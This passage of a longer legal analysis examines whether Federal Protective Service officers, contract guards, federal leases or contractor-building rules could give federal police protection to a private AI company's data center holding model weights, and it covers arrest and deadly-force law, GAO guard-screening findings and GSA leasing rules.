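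Section 1315(e) is limited to property that the government owns or occupies, so a sheriff and a company could not use it to make FPS officers local police for a private campus, even if both agreed. State law might let the sheriff deputize the officers anyway, but the department would still need a federal law allowing it to assign them there.

### Part 139 and its penalties

The Department of Homeland Security published its final rule for Part 139 on June 9, 2025, and set it to take effect on January 1, 2026, so that it could train officers and prepare signs. On November 5, 2025, it made the rule effective that same day, citing unrest and violence near federal buildings, including disorder at an ICE facility in Portland and a September sniper attack on an ICE office in Dallas. It did not invite public comment on the new date, relying on an exception for urgent cases where the usual procedure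 is impracticable.

The Department of Homeland Security amended the rule again on February 9, 2026. *Protection of Federal Property; Technical Amendment* (2026) clarified that people must follow court orders on photography and recording, and that the listed permissions for taking pictures do not override security rules. It also removed references to GSA rules that no longer existed.

Each violation is a Class C misdemeanor, one of the lowest grades of federal crime, with a maximum penalty of 30 days in jail and a $5,000 fine. Officers can issue a citation, much like a traffic ticket. The department argues that this helps in crowds because an officer can release the person and deal with something more serious. Citations also let officers who have no agreement to enforce state law bring a federal charge for conduct that no other federal law covers.

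The eCFR text prohibits disorderly conduct, blocking entrances, making loud or unusual noise and disrupting official work, even when the person is off the property, if the conduct "affects, threatens, or endangers" federal property or people on it. It also prohibits wearing a mask to avoid identification while breaking another law. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS adopts regulation governing the protection of federal property* lists the rule among immigration policy changes, and DHS cited attacks on immigration facilities and officers as reasons for putting it into effect early.

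A person whom officers cited in November or December 2025 could challenge the rule's early start by arguing that the department had no good reason to skip the usual procedure. The issue affects few people because the rule would have been in force from January 1, 2026 anyway.

Whether the rule can apply outside federal property is a more lasting question. In United States v. Holdsworth (1998), a federal court in Colorado refused to apply a GSA rule to a man who had sent threatening faxes from his home, because that rule covered only conduct on the property. Part 139 now covers threats by any means. The department cites in support United States v. Parker (2014), in which a federal appeals court upheld a similar Forest Service rule on conduct that affects, threatens or endangers the agency's property.

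Parker helps the department, but it concerned a different statute. The notices that section 1315(c) requires are on the federal property, and a person on the opposite sidewalk may never see one. Free speech is also a more serious issue outside a government office than in most of a forest. A prosecution for throwing a brick would probably survive these objections, but one for shouting through a megaphone from a public sidewalk would be harder to defend.

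### Broad powers and few standards

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, has criticized section 1315 for granting broad authority with few standards. The statute's text largely supports that criticism. Congress set no training requirement or rule on force, and it did not define how much activity outside a building is "necessary" to protect it. Most of the detailed limits are in guidelines and policies that executive officials can change. Another reason for concern is that some officers went to Portland in 2020 before taking the training that FPS considered important.

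When the department explained Part 139, it described its authority as more limited, pointing to the link required for action outside a building and to citations as an alternative to arrest. In 2020 memoranda, the FPS director also told officers to attend a legal briefing before using the powers. The department can also point to the resemblance to the FBI's arrest power, since Congress uses much the same wording for other federal police.

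These limits are real, but they depend heavily on supervision. The word "affects" in Part 139 could cover a lot of noise on a public street, and the department initially decides when an officer needs to leave the property. If Congress added private data center campuses to section 1315 without new standards, officers could rely on the same flexible wording near a company's fence, where people may be protesting against the company.

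### The intruder, with an FPS officer on duty

Suppose a law put an FPS officer on duty at the company's campus without making the campus federal property or giving her state police powers. Her power to arrest the man without a warrant would depend on what he did.

| What the man does | Likely offense | May she arrest him under section 1315? |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs the fence | Trespass under state law | No |
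| Breaks a window with a hammer | Property damage under state law | No |
| Throws a firebomb at the server building | Federal arson, a felony | Yes |
| Starts copying the weights in front of her | Attempted theft of trade secrets, a federal felony | Yes |
| Leaves with a copy, as a camera recording later shows | Theft of trade secrets, a federal felony | Yes, if the recording gives her reasonable grounds |

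If an armed man climbs the fence of a privately owned compute facility at night, a federal officer can tell him to leave, call the local police and keep him in sight. His gun alone does not give her more authority, because carrying one on private land is not generally a federal crime. The Constitution allows her to stop him briefly and question him if she reasonably suspects a federal crime, but climbing the fence may not justify that suspicion, since he might be a burglar, a protester or someone looking for copper wire.

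Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison under 18 U.S.C. 1832, which also covers attempts. Secret model weights should normally qualify as a trade secret if the company takes reasonable steps to protect them and they have value because competitors do not have them. Weights that the company has already published would not qualify. Prosecutors must also show that the thief meant to give an economic benefit to someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that the theft would injure the owner.

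The officer can arrest him on reasonable grounds, without proof of all this. Walking toward the server building is probably not enough. She would have a much stronger case if he had a storage device in his hand and a map of the server hall, and tried to connect to the right machine. But by then he would be inside the building and close to the files, so she may gain the federal power to arrest him too late to prevent the theft.

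If an armed man turns and points his gun at the officer or a guard, she may shoot. If he keeps the gun lowered and walks on, the gun increases the danger, but she must still judge whether he poses an imminent threat to someone's life. If he drops the gun and runs for the fence with the model weights on a drive, she may chase and arrest him but may not shoot him to get the drive back.

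## What contract guards may do

Section 1315 allows only Department of Homeland Security employees to be given police powers, so it gives none to the contract guards at federal buildings, whom FPS calls Protective Security Officers (PSOs). PSOs wear uniforms and usually carry guns, but their power to detain or shoot someone comes mostly from the same state law that governs guards at a shopping mall.

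A NASA law, which appears under its older number in OpenJurist's *42 USC 2456a*, lets armed employees of the agency's contractors arrest people without a warrant for federal offenses. Their arrest power is close to an FPS officer's, but it applies only while they are guarding property that the United States owns, leases or controls. Because Congress named contractors in that law but not in section 1315, a court would be unlikely to read "employees" in section 1315 as including contract guards.

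### Where a guard's authority comes from

A guard's instructions begin with the contract between FPS and his employer. Each post also has written post orders that set out the guard's duties there. According to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Secure Facilities Act of 2012* (2012), a report on a bill to reform FPS, GAO found in 2009 that some post orders were out of date. The bill would have required FPS to update all of them immediately and review them every two years, but it never became law.

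A contract can require a guard to search visitors' bags, but it cannot by itself give him any power over the visitors, because they never agreed to it. At a federal building, Part 139 provides some of that power.

Part 139 of the Department of Homeland Security's regulations defines a contract guard, or protective security officer (PSO), by employer and duties. Guards screen and inspect people, belongings and vehicles, confront people suspected of breaking the building's rules, and report what they learn to FPS. Where the Facility Security Committee requires inspections, guards can turn away or remove anyone who won't cooperate. They can also stop vehicles that break the driving rules. People on the property must obey a guard's lawful directions, so someone who ignores an order to leave may be committing a federal misdemeanor, though an FPS officer would have to write the citation.

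The department could not use its power to write rules of conduct to give guards an arrest power that Congress reserved for employees. One phrase in Part 139 could be read as doing so. It allows "security personnel", a term that includes PSOs, to take "other appropriate law enforcement action" against a person who fails to comply with security procedures. But the term also includes FPS officers, who do have the power to arrest, and "appropriate" most naturally means whatever the particular person may lawfully do.

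In GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025), FPS officials explain what guards may do when a visitor brings a prohibited item. Suppose a visitor arrives with pepper spray, which may be legal outside but is generally banned inside. He has to take it off the property, and if he refuses, the guard may detain him. If the item is illegal, the guard may seize it. In either case, only FPS personnel can issue a citation or make an arrest.

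The word "detain" is vague. Part 139 supports a short hold at the checkpoint, because an inspection continues until security personnel finish it, but it gives guards no general power to hold someone for the police. A guard who blocks a man's way out and keeps him there for 20 minutes may have made what state law calls a citizen's arrest, even if the guard doesn't call it an arrest. If state law did not allow the arrest, the man could sue for false imprisonment.

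### California and Texas compared

Because state criminal law still applies at most federal buildings, a PSO who transfers to another state could have different powers there. Those powers can differ considerably between California and Texas, for example, which both have many large data centers.

Under section 837 of the California Penal Code, a private person may arrest someone for any public offense, including a misdemeanor, committed or attempted in the private person's presence. A guard who sees someone commit criminal trespass can therefore generally arrest him, but must then hand him over to the police without unnecessary delay. In Texas, article 14.01 of the Code of Criminal Procedure allows a private arrest only for a felony or an offense against the public peace, committed in the guard's presence or view. Ordinary trespass is neither, so although a Texas guard may use reasonable force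 to end the trespass, he has much weaker grounds for holding the trespasser afterward.

Texas is the more permissive of the two on deadly force. Section 9.42 of its Penal Code can excuse someone who shoots to prevent a burglary, or a theft at night, even if only property is in danger. The shooter must reasonably believe that deadly force is immediately necessary. He must also reasonably believe either that nothing else would protect or recover the property, or that lesser force would expose him or someone else to a substantial risk of death or serious injury. A related section extends the defense to someone protecting another person's property at the owner's request, which could cover a hired guard.

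California's courts have taken the opposite position. In People v. Ceballos (1974), a man had rigged a pistol to fire at anyone who opened his garage door, and it hit a teenager who was trying to break in. The state supreme court upheld his conviction because the burglary had not threatened anyone with death or serious injury.

| Situation | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| The guard watches a man commit ordinary trespass | May generally arrest him | Usually may not arrest him, but may use reasonable force to end the trespass |
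| The guard arrives after someone has committed a felony | May arrest a man he has reasonable cause to suspect | Generally may not, with an exception for recovering stolen property |
| A burglar threatens only property | May not shoot | May have a defense if he shoots, under strict conditions |

An FPS officer could not shoot the burglar in either state, because the department's policy rules out deadly force to protect property alone. A Texas guard might therefore have more legal freedom to shoot than a federal officer at the same site. FPS or a private client can and should set a stricter rule in the guard's contract. A guard who broke that rule would answer to his employer, but he would not necessarily lose his defense in criminal court.

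States also license guards and regulate their weapons, so a guard company that moves its staff across a state line may need new licenses for them.

### If the guard makes a mistake

In California, a police officer can lawfully arrest someone on probable cause even if it turns out that nobody committed a felony. A private guard who did not see the offense can lawfully arrest someone only if a felony actually took place, although he may be reasonably mistaken about who committed it.

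Federal employees also have some protection from lawsuits that contractors lack. If an FPS officer wrongly arrests someone while doing her job, the Federal Tort Claims Act generally makes the United States the defendant in a claim under state law, though she can still face some claims under the Constitution. The Act excludes contractors from its definition of a federal agency, so a PSO and his employer would have to rely mainly on state law and insurance, and perhaps on the argument that they were following valid government instructions.

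Federal law protects PSOs when they are attacked. In May 2020 a gunman killed David Patrick Underwood, a PSO who was guarding a federal building and courthouse in Oakland, California. Federal prosecutors charged the killing under a law that covers federal officers and employees and the people who assist them. A guard at a company's campus would probably fall outside that law, because the guard would have no federal officer to assist and no federal property to protect.

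### Guards who cannot leave their posts

In October 2024 the department's inspector general reported that guards generally may not leave their posts to respond to a gunman elsewhere in the building. According to Government Executive's *Oversight of contract security guards at federal buildings is lacking, OIG says*, this is partly because state and local laws differ on self-defense and the authority to detain. The inspector general warned that guards might lack the preparation or authority to deal with physical threats, and that people could be hurt or killed as a result.

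NTEU, a union of federal employees, had told Congress years earlier that most contract guards had no arrest authority and stood at fixed posts they could not leave.

If the only guard at an entrance runs toward a gunshot upstairs, a second attacker can walk in behind him, which is a practical reason to keep some guards at their posts. This reason is weaker in a building with several guards, and it doesn't explain why state law should decide whether guards stay.

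Guards act when they are confronted with a threat. *Examining the Effectiveness of the Federal Protective Service* (2024), a hearing record from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes an attack in April 2022 in which a man with a knife entered a federal building in Augusta, Maine, and assaulted a guard, and another guard shot him. That August, guards stopped an armed man from breaking into the FBI's office in Cincinnati. Private guards can do these things without police powers because every state allows people to defend themselves and others. But that right is a poor basis for sending a guard to search a building for a gunman.

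FPS inspectors found deficiencies during 786 visits to guard posts between July 2019 and September 2023. The inspector general reviewed records for 258 of those visits and found that guards lacked knowledge of operational procedures in 218 of them. In Pittsburgh, a guard told a visitor to leave his gun in the bushes so that he could come back in. FPS also failed to carry out a required follow-up inspection after half of the 258 visits.

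The department objected that visits with deficiencies were less than one percent of all the visits FPS made in that period. The objection is fair for the 218 cases, which came only from visits with deficiencies and so are weak evidence about the typical guard. It does not affect the missing follow-ups or the finding that guards lack the authority to respond.

### Proposals to give guards more power

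The inspector general noted that FPS was working with the White House's budget office on a bill to give contract guards limited firearm and arrest authority. A House committee had approved a public buildings bill with similar provisions in May 2015, according to Federal Times' *New bill arms security contractors in federal buildings* (2015). That bill would have let guards carry firearms in federal buildings regardless of state law, and detain people without a warrant for offenses they saw or on reasonable grounds to believe the person had broken the law. FPS was still seeking similar authority nine years later, so the guards did not get those powers.

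A member of the House tried again with a bill in November 2023. LegiPlex's *Federal Protective Service Reform Act of 2023*, a summary on a bill-tracking site, describes a proposal to let contract guards carry firearms on duty and detain suspects in specific circumstances and places, with continuing training. The bill went to a subcommittee the day after it was introduced, the last action listed in Congress Docket's *Federal Protective Service Reform Act of 2023*, and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Its formal title referred to contract guards of GSA's Public Buildings Service, so it was aimed at government buildings, and applying it to a private data center would have been odd.

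The later FPS draft does not appear to have become law either, and it is unclear whether anyone in Congress has introduced it. Guards remain subject to the differing state laws that the inspector general described.

The case for a federal standard is that guards in Texas and California do the same job for the same client and should be able to follow the same training. A single standard would also let FPS write one set of orders for responding to an attack inside a building. The main argument against it is that thousands of private employees would gain power over the public when FPS already struggles to supervise them in their present, more limited role. GAO's recent work provides some support for that argument.

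### What the covert tests found

In 27 tests at 14 federal buildings, GAO investigators tried to enter with a baton, pepper spray or a multi-purpose tool with a knife in a bag. Guards detected the prohibited item in 14 of the tests. GAO released the preliminary result at the House hearing in July 2024 and the full report in March 2025.

The tests do not give a national failure rate because GAO chose the buildings for variety rather than at random. They were in six of the 11 FPS regions, and all housed offices that the public visits. GAO classed 11 of them as high-risk and three as low-risk. Even if GAO had picked the buildings at random, the results of 27 tests would be consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about a third to a little over two-thirds. GAO also did not investigate why individual guards missed the items.

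FPS's own tests, which are more numerous, had similar results. GAO found 488 usable records from fiscal years 2020 through 2023, and guards had missed the item in about half of those tests too. Some of these tests involved firearms or bomb components, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, so the failures were not limited to small items that are easy to overlook. The data on causes are poor, because FPS attributed most failures to a "human factor" even where its own notes indicated faulty equipment or a badly done second search.

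Guards also found more than 750,000 prohibited items over those four years. Screening clearly keeps many such items out of federal buildings, but nobody knows how many got through, so the success rate is unknown. Detection may have improved somewhat over the longer term. GAO reported in 2010 that guards had detected the item in 18 of 53 FPS tests, about a third, although the older tests may not have been equally difficult.

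The tests measured only whether guards could find a knife in a bag, which is a different skill from judging whether to detain someone or fire a gun. Still, if FPS cannot explain why its guards fail at a task they do all day, it would have trouble showing that they are ready to make those harder judgments.

### The tracking system and the House bill

FPS has had difficulty even confirming that guards are at their posts. In 2018 it began introducing the Post Tracking System, which was supposed to check each guard's identity and training at sign-in and show FPS in real time which posts were staffed. In an April 2022 test, the system failed 782 of 1,487 required tasks. By January 2025, FPS officials had told GAO that most of the problems were fixed, but they provided no documents to support this.

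Paper sign-in sheets therefore remain the official record. When GAO asked who had been on duty during its covert tests, FPS could not use the system to find out. FPS had spent about $27 million on the system by the end of fiscal year 2024.

The tracking failures made guard shortages harder to manage. The Internal Revenue Service closed 30 taxpayer assistance centers for a full day between fiscal year 2022 and GAO's review because no guard was available, and the Social Security Administration counted 510 office closures of several hours or more over three fiscal years. The agencies said earlier warning would have helped them respond, although a working tracking system would not have supplied the missing guards. When a guard doesn't show up, FPS may send one of its own officers to open the office, which takes that officer away from police work.

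In September 2025 the House passed the Personnel Oversight and Shift Tracking Act (H.R. 3425), which responds to these findings, by a vote of 402 to 0. Government Executive's *Oversight of contract security guards at federal buildings* reports that the bill would give FPS six months to decide whether to repair or replace the system. FPS would also have to adopt a standard process for collecting and analyzing covert test results. Guards who failed a test would need corrective training that addresses why they failed, according to FEDweek's *House passes measures on security space sharing in federal buildings*.

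The bill would leave guards as contractors. According to PRIA, a bill tracker, contract employees who protect federal property under section 1315 would not be treated as federal employees under one provision. That would make it harder to argue that closer FPS control over guards' training and testing had made them department employees, whom the Secretary could designate as officers. None of the published summaries mentions a new power to arrest.

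In July 2026, PRIA still listed the bill as having passed the House and showed no Senate vote. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in January 2027.

The 2012 Senate bill would have required a study of whether to make the guards federal employees. An amendment to remove the study failed in committee, but the bill did not become law. Under present law, the guards can become eligible for designation only if the department hires them as employees, and each would still need to be designated and trained.

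### Contract guards at the company's gate

If FPS extended one of its guard contracts to the AI company's campus, the guards would be uniformed and trained in screening. They would have no federal police power, because contract guards don't have it at federal buildings either.

Contract guards would also lose the limited authority that Part 139 gives them, because the campus is not federal property. A visitor who ignored a guard there would not be breaking a federal rule. An owner may set conditions for entering its land, so the guards could still search bags and turn people away with the company's permission, but the company's existing guards can already do that.

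The change might even bring new restrictions. The Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and seizures by the government, does not ordinarily apply to a company's own guards. But if the government hired the guards and directed their searches, a court would probably treat them as acting for the government. The guards would then be subject to constitutional limits but still unable to make a federal arrest.

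When the armed man climbs the fence, a PSO in California could probably arrest him for trespass, if the PSO's post orders let him leave the gate and he was willing to approach someone with a gun. A PSO in Texas would have to order the intruder to leave and call the local police, unless the intruder committed a more serious offense in front of him. In either state, the PSO could shoot if the intruder raised the gun at someone. If the intruder kept the gun lowered and began forcing the door of the server building, the PSO in Texas might have a defense for shooting him to prevent a burglary.

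## Leasing space to a federal agency

A lease is the most common way for a privately owned building to come under FPS protection. When a federal agency rents rooms and works in them, the government occupies those rooms, so section 1315 covers them however the word "secured" is interpreted. An AI company could therefore bring FPS onto its campus by renting space to an agency. But the officers would be there to protect the agency's rooms, so the company's own server halls would benefit only when a threat to them also threatened the agency, or when an officer happened to be nearby.

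### From a request for space to a lease

GSA finds space for every federal agency that lacks its own leasing authority. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The General Services Administration's Lease Acquisition Process* (2026), GSA controls about 180 million square feet of leased space, or 65 percent of the federal total. An agency starts by telling its regional GSA office how many employees it must house, how much floor area it needs and what kind of space it wants. A feasibility study, which takes about 25 weeks, then compares leasing with other options, such as buying a building or staying in the current space.

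If leasing looks like the best option, GSA defines the area where the space must be and advertises for it. Its staff tour suitable buildings, invite proposals from the owners, negotiate, and choose among the acceptable offers based on cost and value. A company that wants a federal tenant would normally have to win this competition. Federal contracting law makes exceptions for needs that only one supplier can meet. An agency might qualify for an exception if its staff must work beside a particular developer's machines, but it would not if it just needs a server room.

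Section 585 of the U.S. Code's *Title 40—Public Buildings, Property, and Works* lets the GSA Administrator lease space from a private owner "for the accommodation of a federal agency". The building may already exist, or the owner may be building it for the agency. The lease may not bind the government for more than 20 years. GSA can later move a different agency into the space, so the owner could not count on keeping its original tenant. Under GSA's *Authority to lease* (2026), a section of its acquisition manual, only contracting officers may enter into leases, so a promise from a Cabinet secretary would not create a tenancy.

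A lease needs approval from two congressional committees, one in each chamber, if its estimated annual rent exceeds a threshold, which was $3.961 million for fiscal year 2026. GSA adjusts the threshold each year, so the figure for fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, may differ slightly. For leases above the threshold, GSA must send the committees a prospectus that describes the space and the agency that will use it, with a statement from the Administrator that no suitable space is available in federal buildings. According to the Congressional Research Service, it takes an average of 20 months to get from the regional office's first draft to the committees' approval. Under GSA's *RLP Exhibit X Prospectus* (2026), if GSA has no approved prospectus, it will award a lease only if the rent stays within the threshold.

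This is unlikely to get easier soon. In a September letter to the committees, the head of GSA (2026) asked Congress to raise the threshold to $75 million, but only for routine and emergency maintenance.

After GSA signs the lease, the owner fits out the space to the agreed design. Security experts from the Department of Homeland Security typically join the final inspection, and then the agency moves in. An agency with its own leasing authority can lease space without GSA, but it may have its own security force, in which case FPS might have no role.

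### The security level and the committee

The government also gives the space a facility security level, from I (the lowest) to V, using a scale from the Interagency Security Committee, a group of federal agencies that sets security standards for civilian federal buildings. The level depends on the importance of the tenant's mission, the building's symbolic value, the number of people, the floor area and the threats against the tenants. Because these factors describe the federal use of the building, the company's model weights next door would probably count only if they also made the agency a more likely target.

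A sympathetic agency could not get level V just by asking for it. When an agency requires a higher level, GSA's *Global Request for Lease Proposal (RLP) Template R100* (2026) tells leasing staff to check with FPS that it is appropriate.

The Facility Security Committee then decides on guards, cameras and screening. Its members represent the federal tenants, the organization that provides security and the federal agency that owns or leases the space. The committee can start work before anyone moves in, because under Part 139 the Department of Homeland Security adds the planned tenants and the project team to it while a lease is pending. A private landlord is not a member, even if it works in the same building. If only one agency rents space, under Part 139 that agency's senior official there decides whether to require screening.

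FPS recommends security measures but does not impose them. If it recommends an armed guard at the door of the leased hall, the committee has 90 days to tell the Secretary whether it will adopt the recommendation and what that would cost. The committee may refuse, but it must justify accepting the risk. These requirements come from a 2024 law that the U.S. Code prints with section 1315 and that expires in December 2029. The agency would pay for the guard, so it would have little reason to approve a second one for a door that leads only to the company's servers.

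Nor does a lease guarantee that FPS will post an officer on the campus, since it may only inspect the space and answer calls.

### Where the federal space ends

Part 139 protects federal buildings "or portions thereof", so its rules can apply to one floor of an office tower and not to the floor above. Its definition of "Federal facility" is less clear, because it covers a building that the government leases "in whole or in part" and that federal employees or contractor workers regularly occupy. A prosecutor could argue that renting one room makes the whole building a federal facility.

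The facility is better read as only the part of the building that the government leases. Otherwise, a dentist's office on the third floor would become federal property when the Social Security Administration rented the ground floor. The limits Congress placed on the department's rules also support the narrower reading.

Shared lobbies, corridors and parking lots are harder to classify. A tenant ordinarily has a right to use them, and GSA leases have commonly let the government post the federal rules of conduct there. This gives some support to treating a shared lobby as federally occupied. Even if the lobby is not federally occupied, officers may work outside the federal space to the extent needed to protect it. An FPS officer could act against a man threatening federal employees in the lobby, but she would have a much weaker basis for intervening in a quarrel there between the company and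 one of its suppliers.

The same limit applies outdoors. The immigration office in Portland, Oregon, is reportedly in a privately owned building that the government leases. In its 2025 proposal, the Department of Homeland Security cited 2018 protests there as an example of people gathering on a street or sidewalk beside FPS-protected property. They formed human barricades, set out boards with nails sticking up, and threw things at the property and the people on it. FPS officers could investigate because the conduct was directed at a federal office.

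Portland also illustrates a risk for landlords, because the protesters came because of the tenant. A company that rents a hall to an unpopular agency could gain protection from federal officers but also attract the protests that make them necessary.

### Guns in leased space

A separate law, 18 U.S.C. 930, bans guns and other dangerous weapons in federal facilities. It defines a federal facility as a building "or part thereof" that the federal government owns or leases and where federal employees are regularly present to do their jobs. A single leased hall can therefore qualify without the rest of the building.

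Knowingly bringing a weapon into such a place carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the person intends someone to use it in a crime. To convict someone of the basic offense, prosecutors must show that the government had posted notice of the ban at the public entrances or that the person knew about the ban.

A server hall may fail this definition because so few people work in it. A hall where ten federal engineers work every day qualifies, but one that holds federal servers and is visited once a month by a contractor's technician probably does not, since the law requires federal employees. Part 139 also counts contractor workers who regularly occupy the space, so the same hall could be a federal facility under the department's rules but fall outside the weapons law.

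The ban could also apply to the company's own armed guards if their rounds took them through the leased hall. The law exempts some lawful carrying, but before signing the lease, a careful landlord would settle with the agency whether the guards are exempt.

### One hall out of forty

Suppose the company's campus has 1 million square feet. It contains 40 server halls of 20,000 square feet each, and another 200,000 square feet of offices, corridors, and power and cooling equipment. An agency leases one hall, or 2 percent of the floor area, and a dozen federal employees work there. They and the company's staff share an entrance and a corridor totaling 10,000 square feet. The company keeps its model weights in other halls.

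| Part of the campus | Share of floor area | What FPS may do there |
|---|---|---|
| The leased hall | 2% | Protect the hall and everyone in it, and enforce Part 139 and the weapons law |
| The shared entrance and corridor | 1% | Protect the federal employees and their way in; whether Part 139 applies is open to argument |
| Everything else, including the halls with the weights | 97% | Act only as far as protecting the leased hall requires |

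If the man with the gun climbs the fence at night while an FPS officer is on duty in the leased hall, she has a fair reason to step outside and find out where he is going. If he walks up to the federal hall, she can order him back and stop him from entering. If he gets in with the gun, he has probably committed a federal offense in front of her, and she can arrest him. If he turns toward a company hall 300 yards away, her reason for following him weakens as he gets farther from the federal hall, and the weapons ban does not apply at the company hall.

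If an FPS officer looked down the shared corridor and saw someone trying to copy the weights, she could still arrest him for attempted theft of trade secrets. The company gets this protection only incidentally, from having a federal tenant. It depends on where the officer happens to be, and the lease would not oblige FPS to patrol the other 39 halls.

Leasing space to a federal agency protects a facility better against sabotage than against theft. Damage from a bomb or fire in a neighboring hall could reach the agency's hall, and an attack on shared power or cooling equipment could shut down the agency's machines. FPS officers could act against any of these because they endanger the federal space. Copying a file in another hall does not harm the agency, so the lease would be less help to a company that worries most about theft of its model weights.

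Even this small lease might have to go to the committees. For 20,000 square feet, the 2026 threshold is about $198 per square foot a year, which is far more than an ordinary office costs, but data center owners usually price their halls by electrical capacity. At an assumed rent of $150 per kilowatt per month, a hall with 2.2 megawatts of power would reach the threshold, and a hall full of AI chips could need much more power than that. An agency could stay below the limit by renting a room with modest power, if its work required no more.

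### Leasing the whole campus

The company could try to get the weights inside the federal space by leasing the government the whole campus and staying on as before. If an agency actually used all of it, FPS could protect the buildings, the grounds and everyone there, including the company's employees. Part 139 would apply from the fence inward, so climbing into a closed area could be a federal offense.

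Because of its cost, the plan would have to go to the committees immediately. A lease of a million square feet would stay under the threshold only if the company charged less than $4 per square foot a year. GSA would have to explain in the prospectus why the agency needed the space, and the agency could not honestly claim to need 40 halls if it had work for only one.

The lease statute, section 585, mentions subletting only where the Administrator finds that part of an unexpired lease is surplus. To let the company back in as a subtenant, GSA would have to declare space surplus just after renting it on the ground that an agency needed it. The parties could instead write the company's continued use into the lease, but the company would then still occupy most of the campus. Section 1315 covers property "occupied" by the government and does not mention property it merely leases.

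A government lawyer could reply that a lease is a kind of property, which the government owns while the lease lasts. That argument has some force for a rented office that is empty between two federal tenants, but it is much less persuasive where the landlord has continued to occupy the space.

The company might not want the arrangement anyway, because it could lose unrestricted access to the space it leases out. Congress passed the Secure Federal LEASEs Act in 2020 because of worries about foreign-owned buildings. The Act covers high-security space (levels III to V) that federal employees will use for nonmilitary work. The owner, and anyone who maintains the space for the owner, may enter only with the federal tenant's prior approval, which the tenant may give only if it decides that access is clearly consistent with its own mission.

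Any site important enough to justify armed federal officers would presumably be at level III or above, so the company would need an agency's permission to reach the machines that hold its own weights. The same access rule would apply to a single hall at that level, so the company could not easily store a copy of the weights in the agency's room. Before signing the lease, the company would also have to disclose whether its immediate or highest-level owner was foreign, a duty that extends to those who finance the space.

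### Buying computing time

Many agencies that use a commercial data center rent no space in it. They pay for computing time on the company's machines, and their staff connect remotely. The contract might be worth far more than the lease of a data hall, but it gives the government no space to occupy. Without a federal tenant, the building has no Facility Security Committee.

The building would not become federal property even if the agency owned the data it sends there or installed its own server. Federal investigators could still pursue someone who broke into the machines, because computer crime law applies nationwide. The contract could also require the company to hire more guards or build a stronger fence. These protections may be worthwhile, but they would not bring in FPS officers.

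Reserving particular servers for the agency would change little if the company still owned them and controlled the room. The case is closer if the agency rents a locked cage inside a hall and its employees work on equipment there. The agency then has its own space, so the analysis is the same as for the leased hall. FPS could protect the cage, but nearly all of the campus would be outside it.

### A lease made to obtain police

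Critics would call any such lease a pretext. Congress let GSA lease space to accommodate agencies, but this lease would serve the landlord, since the agency would take a room it doesn't need so that federal police will come to a private campus. The lease would use public money for one company's security and get around the limits Congress placed on section 1315.

Other rules support the objection. Executive Order 12411, which President Reagan signed in 1983, directs agencies to reduce their space to what their known missions require. A more recent law requires agencies to report how much they use their rented offices and to have procedures for giving an office back if its use falls below 60 percent for six months in a year. That law exempts intelligence agencies and might not apply to a server hall, because it covers office space. It still shows that Congress does not want agencies to pay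 for unused space.

A court can also reject a government decision when the official reason for it is false. In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the Supreme Court blocked the government from adding a citizenship question to the census on the reasons it had given, because the evidence showed the main one was contrived. If internal emails showed that an agency had no use for the hall and rented it only to bring in FPS, a challenger would rely on that case.

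The best reply is that an agency can have more than one motive. An agency that tests AI models might have a sound reason to put its staff and its isolated computers next to a developer's machines. If so, the lease plainly accommodates a federal agency, even if the company is also glad to have officers nearby. The census decision supports this reply, since the Court said that judges may not reject an agency's stated reason merely because it also had unstated ones. Section 1315 also covers property the government occupies, regardless of why it moved in.

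This reply works only if the agency really uses the space. Twelve engineers working there every day would be good evidence that it does. A locked room with one idle server would raise the suspicion that the agency had leased the space to station police there. A competing landlord who lost the lease, the agency's inspector general, or the committees, if the rent was high enough, would probably be best placed to object. Someone whom FPS arrested in the hall for a federal felony would have a harder time, since a flawed lease, like a faulty designation, would not necessarily invalidate the arrest.

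The objection is therefore weak if an agency leases one hall and actually uses it, but strong if the agency leases the whole campus and the company stays in place. Only the campus lease would put the weights inside the federal space.

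## Contractor buildings and private buildings on federal land

An AI company might get federal protection in two ways without renting anything to the government. Part 139 counts some contractors' buildings as "Federal facilities", but this wording is of almost no help to an ordinary AI developer. The government has also offered some of its own land for private AI data centers. Building there could bring in federal police, though usually not from FPS.

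### The contractor sentence

The first sentence of the definition of a federal facility covers buildings that the government owns or leases and that federal employees or contractor workers regularly occupy. The second sentence, in the rule the Department of Homeland Security published in June 2025, adds "any building or structure acquired by a contractor through ownership or leasehold interest", even if the contractor acquires only part of it. The contractor must have acquired it "solely for the purpose of executing a nonmilitary Federal mission or function", and an agency must direct the work.

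The word "solely" rules out most AI data centers, because a building with even one commercial customer would fail the test. "Nonmilitary" excludes a building that a company runs for the armed forces. The requirement of agency direction suggests that buying computing time is not enough, because the agency chooses the service it wants but does not tell the company how to run the building.

"Acquired" may not cover a hall that a company built for commercial customers and later gave over entirely to an agency, because the company did not acquire it solely for federal work. A court might look at the hall's present use instead, but a criminal defendant charged under the rules would argue for the narrower meaning.

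The sentence matches Executive Order 14111, published in the Federal Register as *Interagency Security Committee* (2023), word for word. President Biden signed the order to re-establish the committee that defines the facility security levels. When the Department of Homeland Security proposed Part 139, it said it had derived the definition from section 1315. But section 1315 does not mention contractors' buildings, so the department almost certainly copied the definition from the order.

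The order replaced one from 1995, which dealt with buildings where federal employees worked. CISA, the cybersecurity agency that publishes the committee's standards, still describes them in that narrower way in *Interagency Security Committee Policies, Standards, Best Practices, Guidance Documents, and White Papers*.

A broad definition makes sense in an order about security standards. If an agency moves its work into a contractor's building, the people and records there still need good locks and cameras, and the President can tell the agency to arrange them. But only Congress can grant police powers. The order also states that it does not affect the authority the law gives any agency, so it could not have expanded section 1315.

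### Facility and property

Part 139 uses the term "Federal facility" only in its provisions on posting the rules of conduct, inspecting people at entrances, taking photographs, and climbing on any part of a facility. Most of the prohibitions, including the one on trespass, refer to "Federal property" instead, and the scope provision ties all of Part 139 to federal property.

FPS officers can therefore enforce the rules at a contractor's building only if the government owns, occupies or secures it and the Secretary is responsible for protecting it. The posting rule supports this reading, because it applies to each federal facility "under the protection responsibility of the Secretary". Those words would be unnecessary if the Secretary were responsible for every federal facility.

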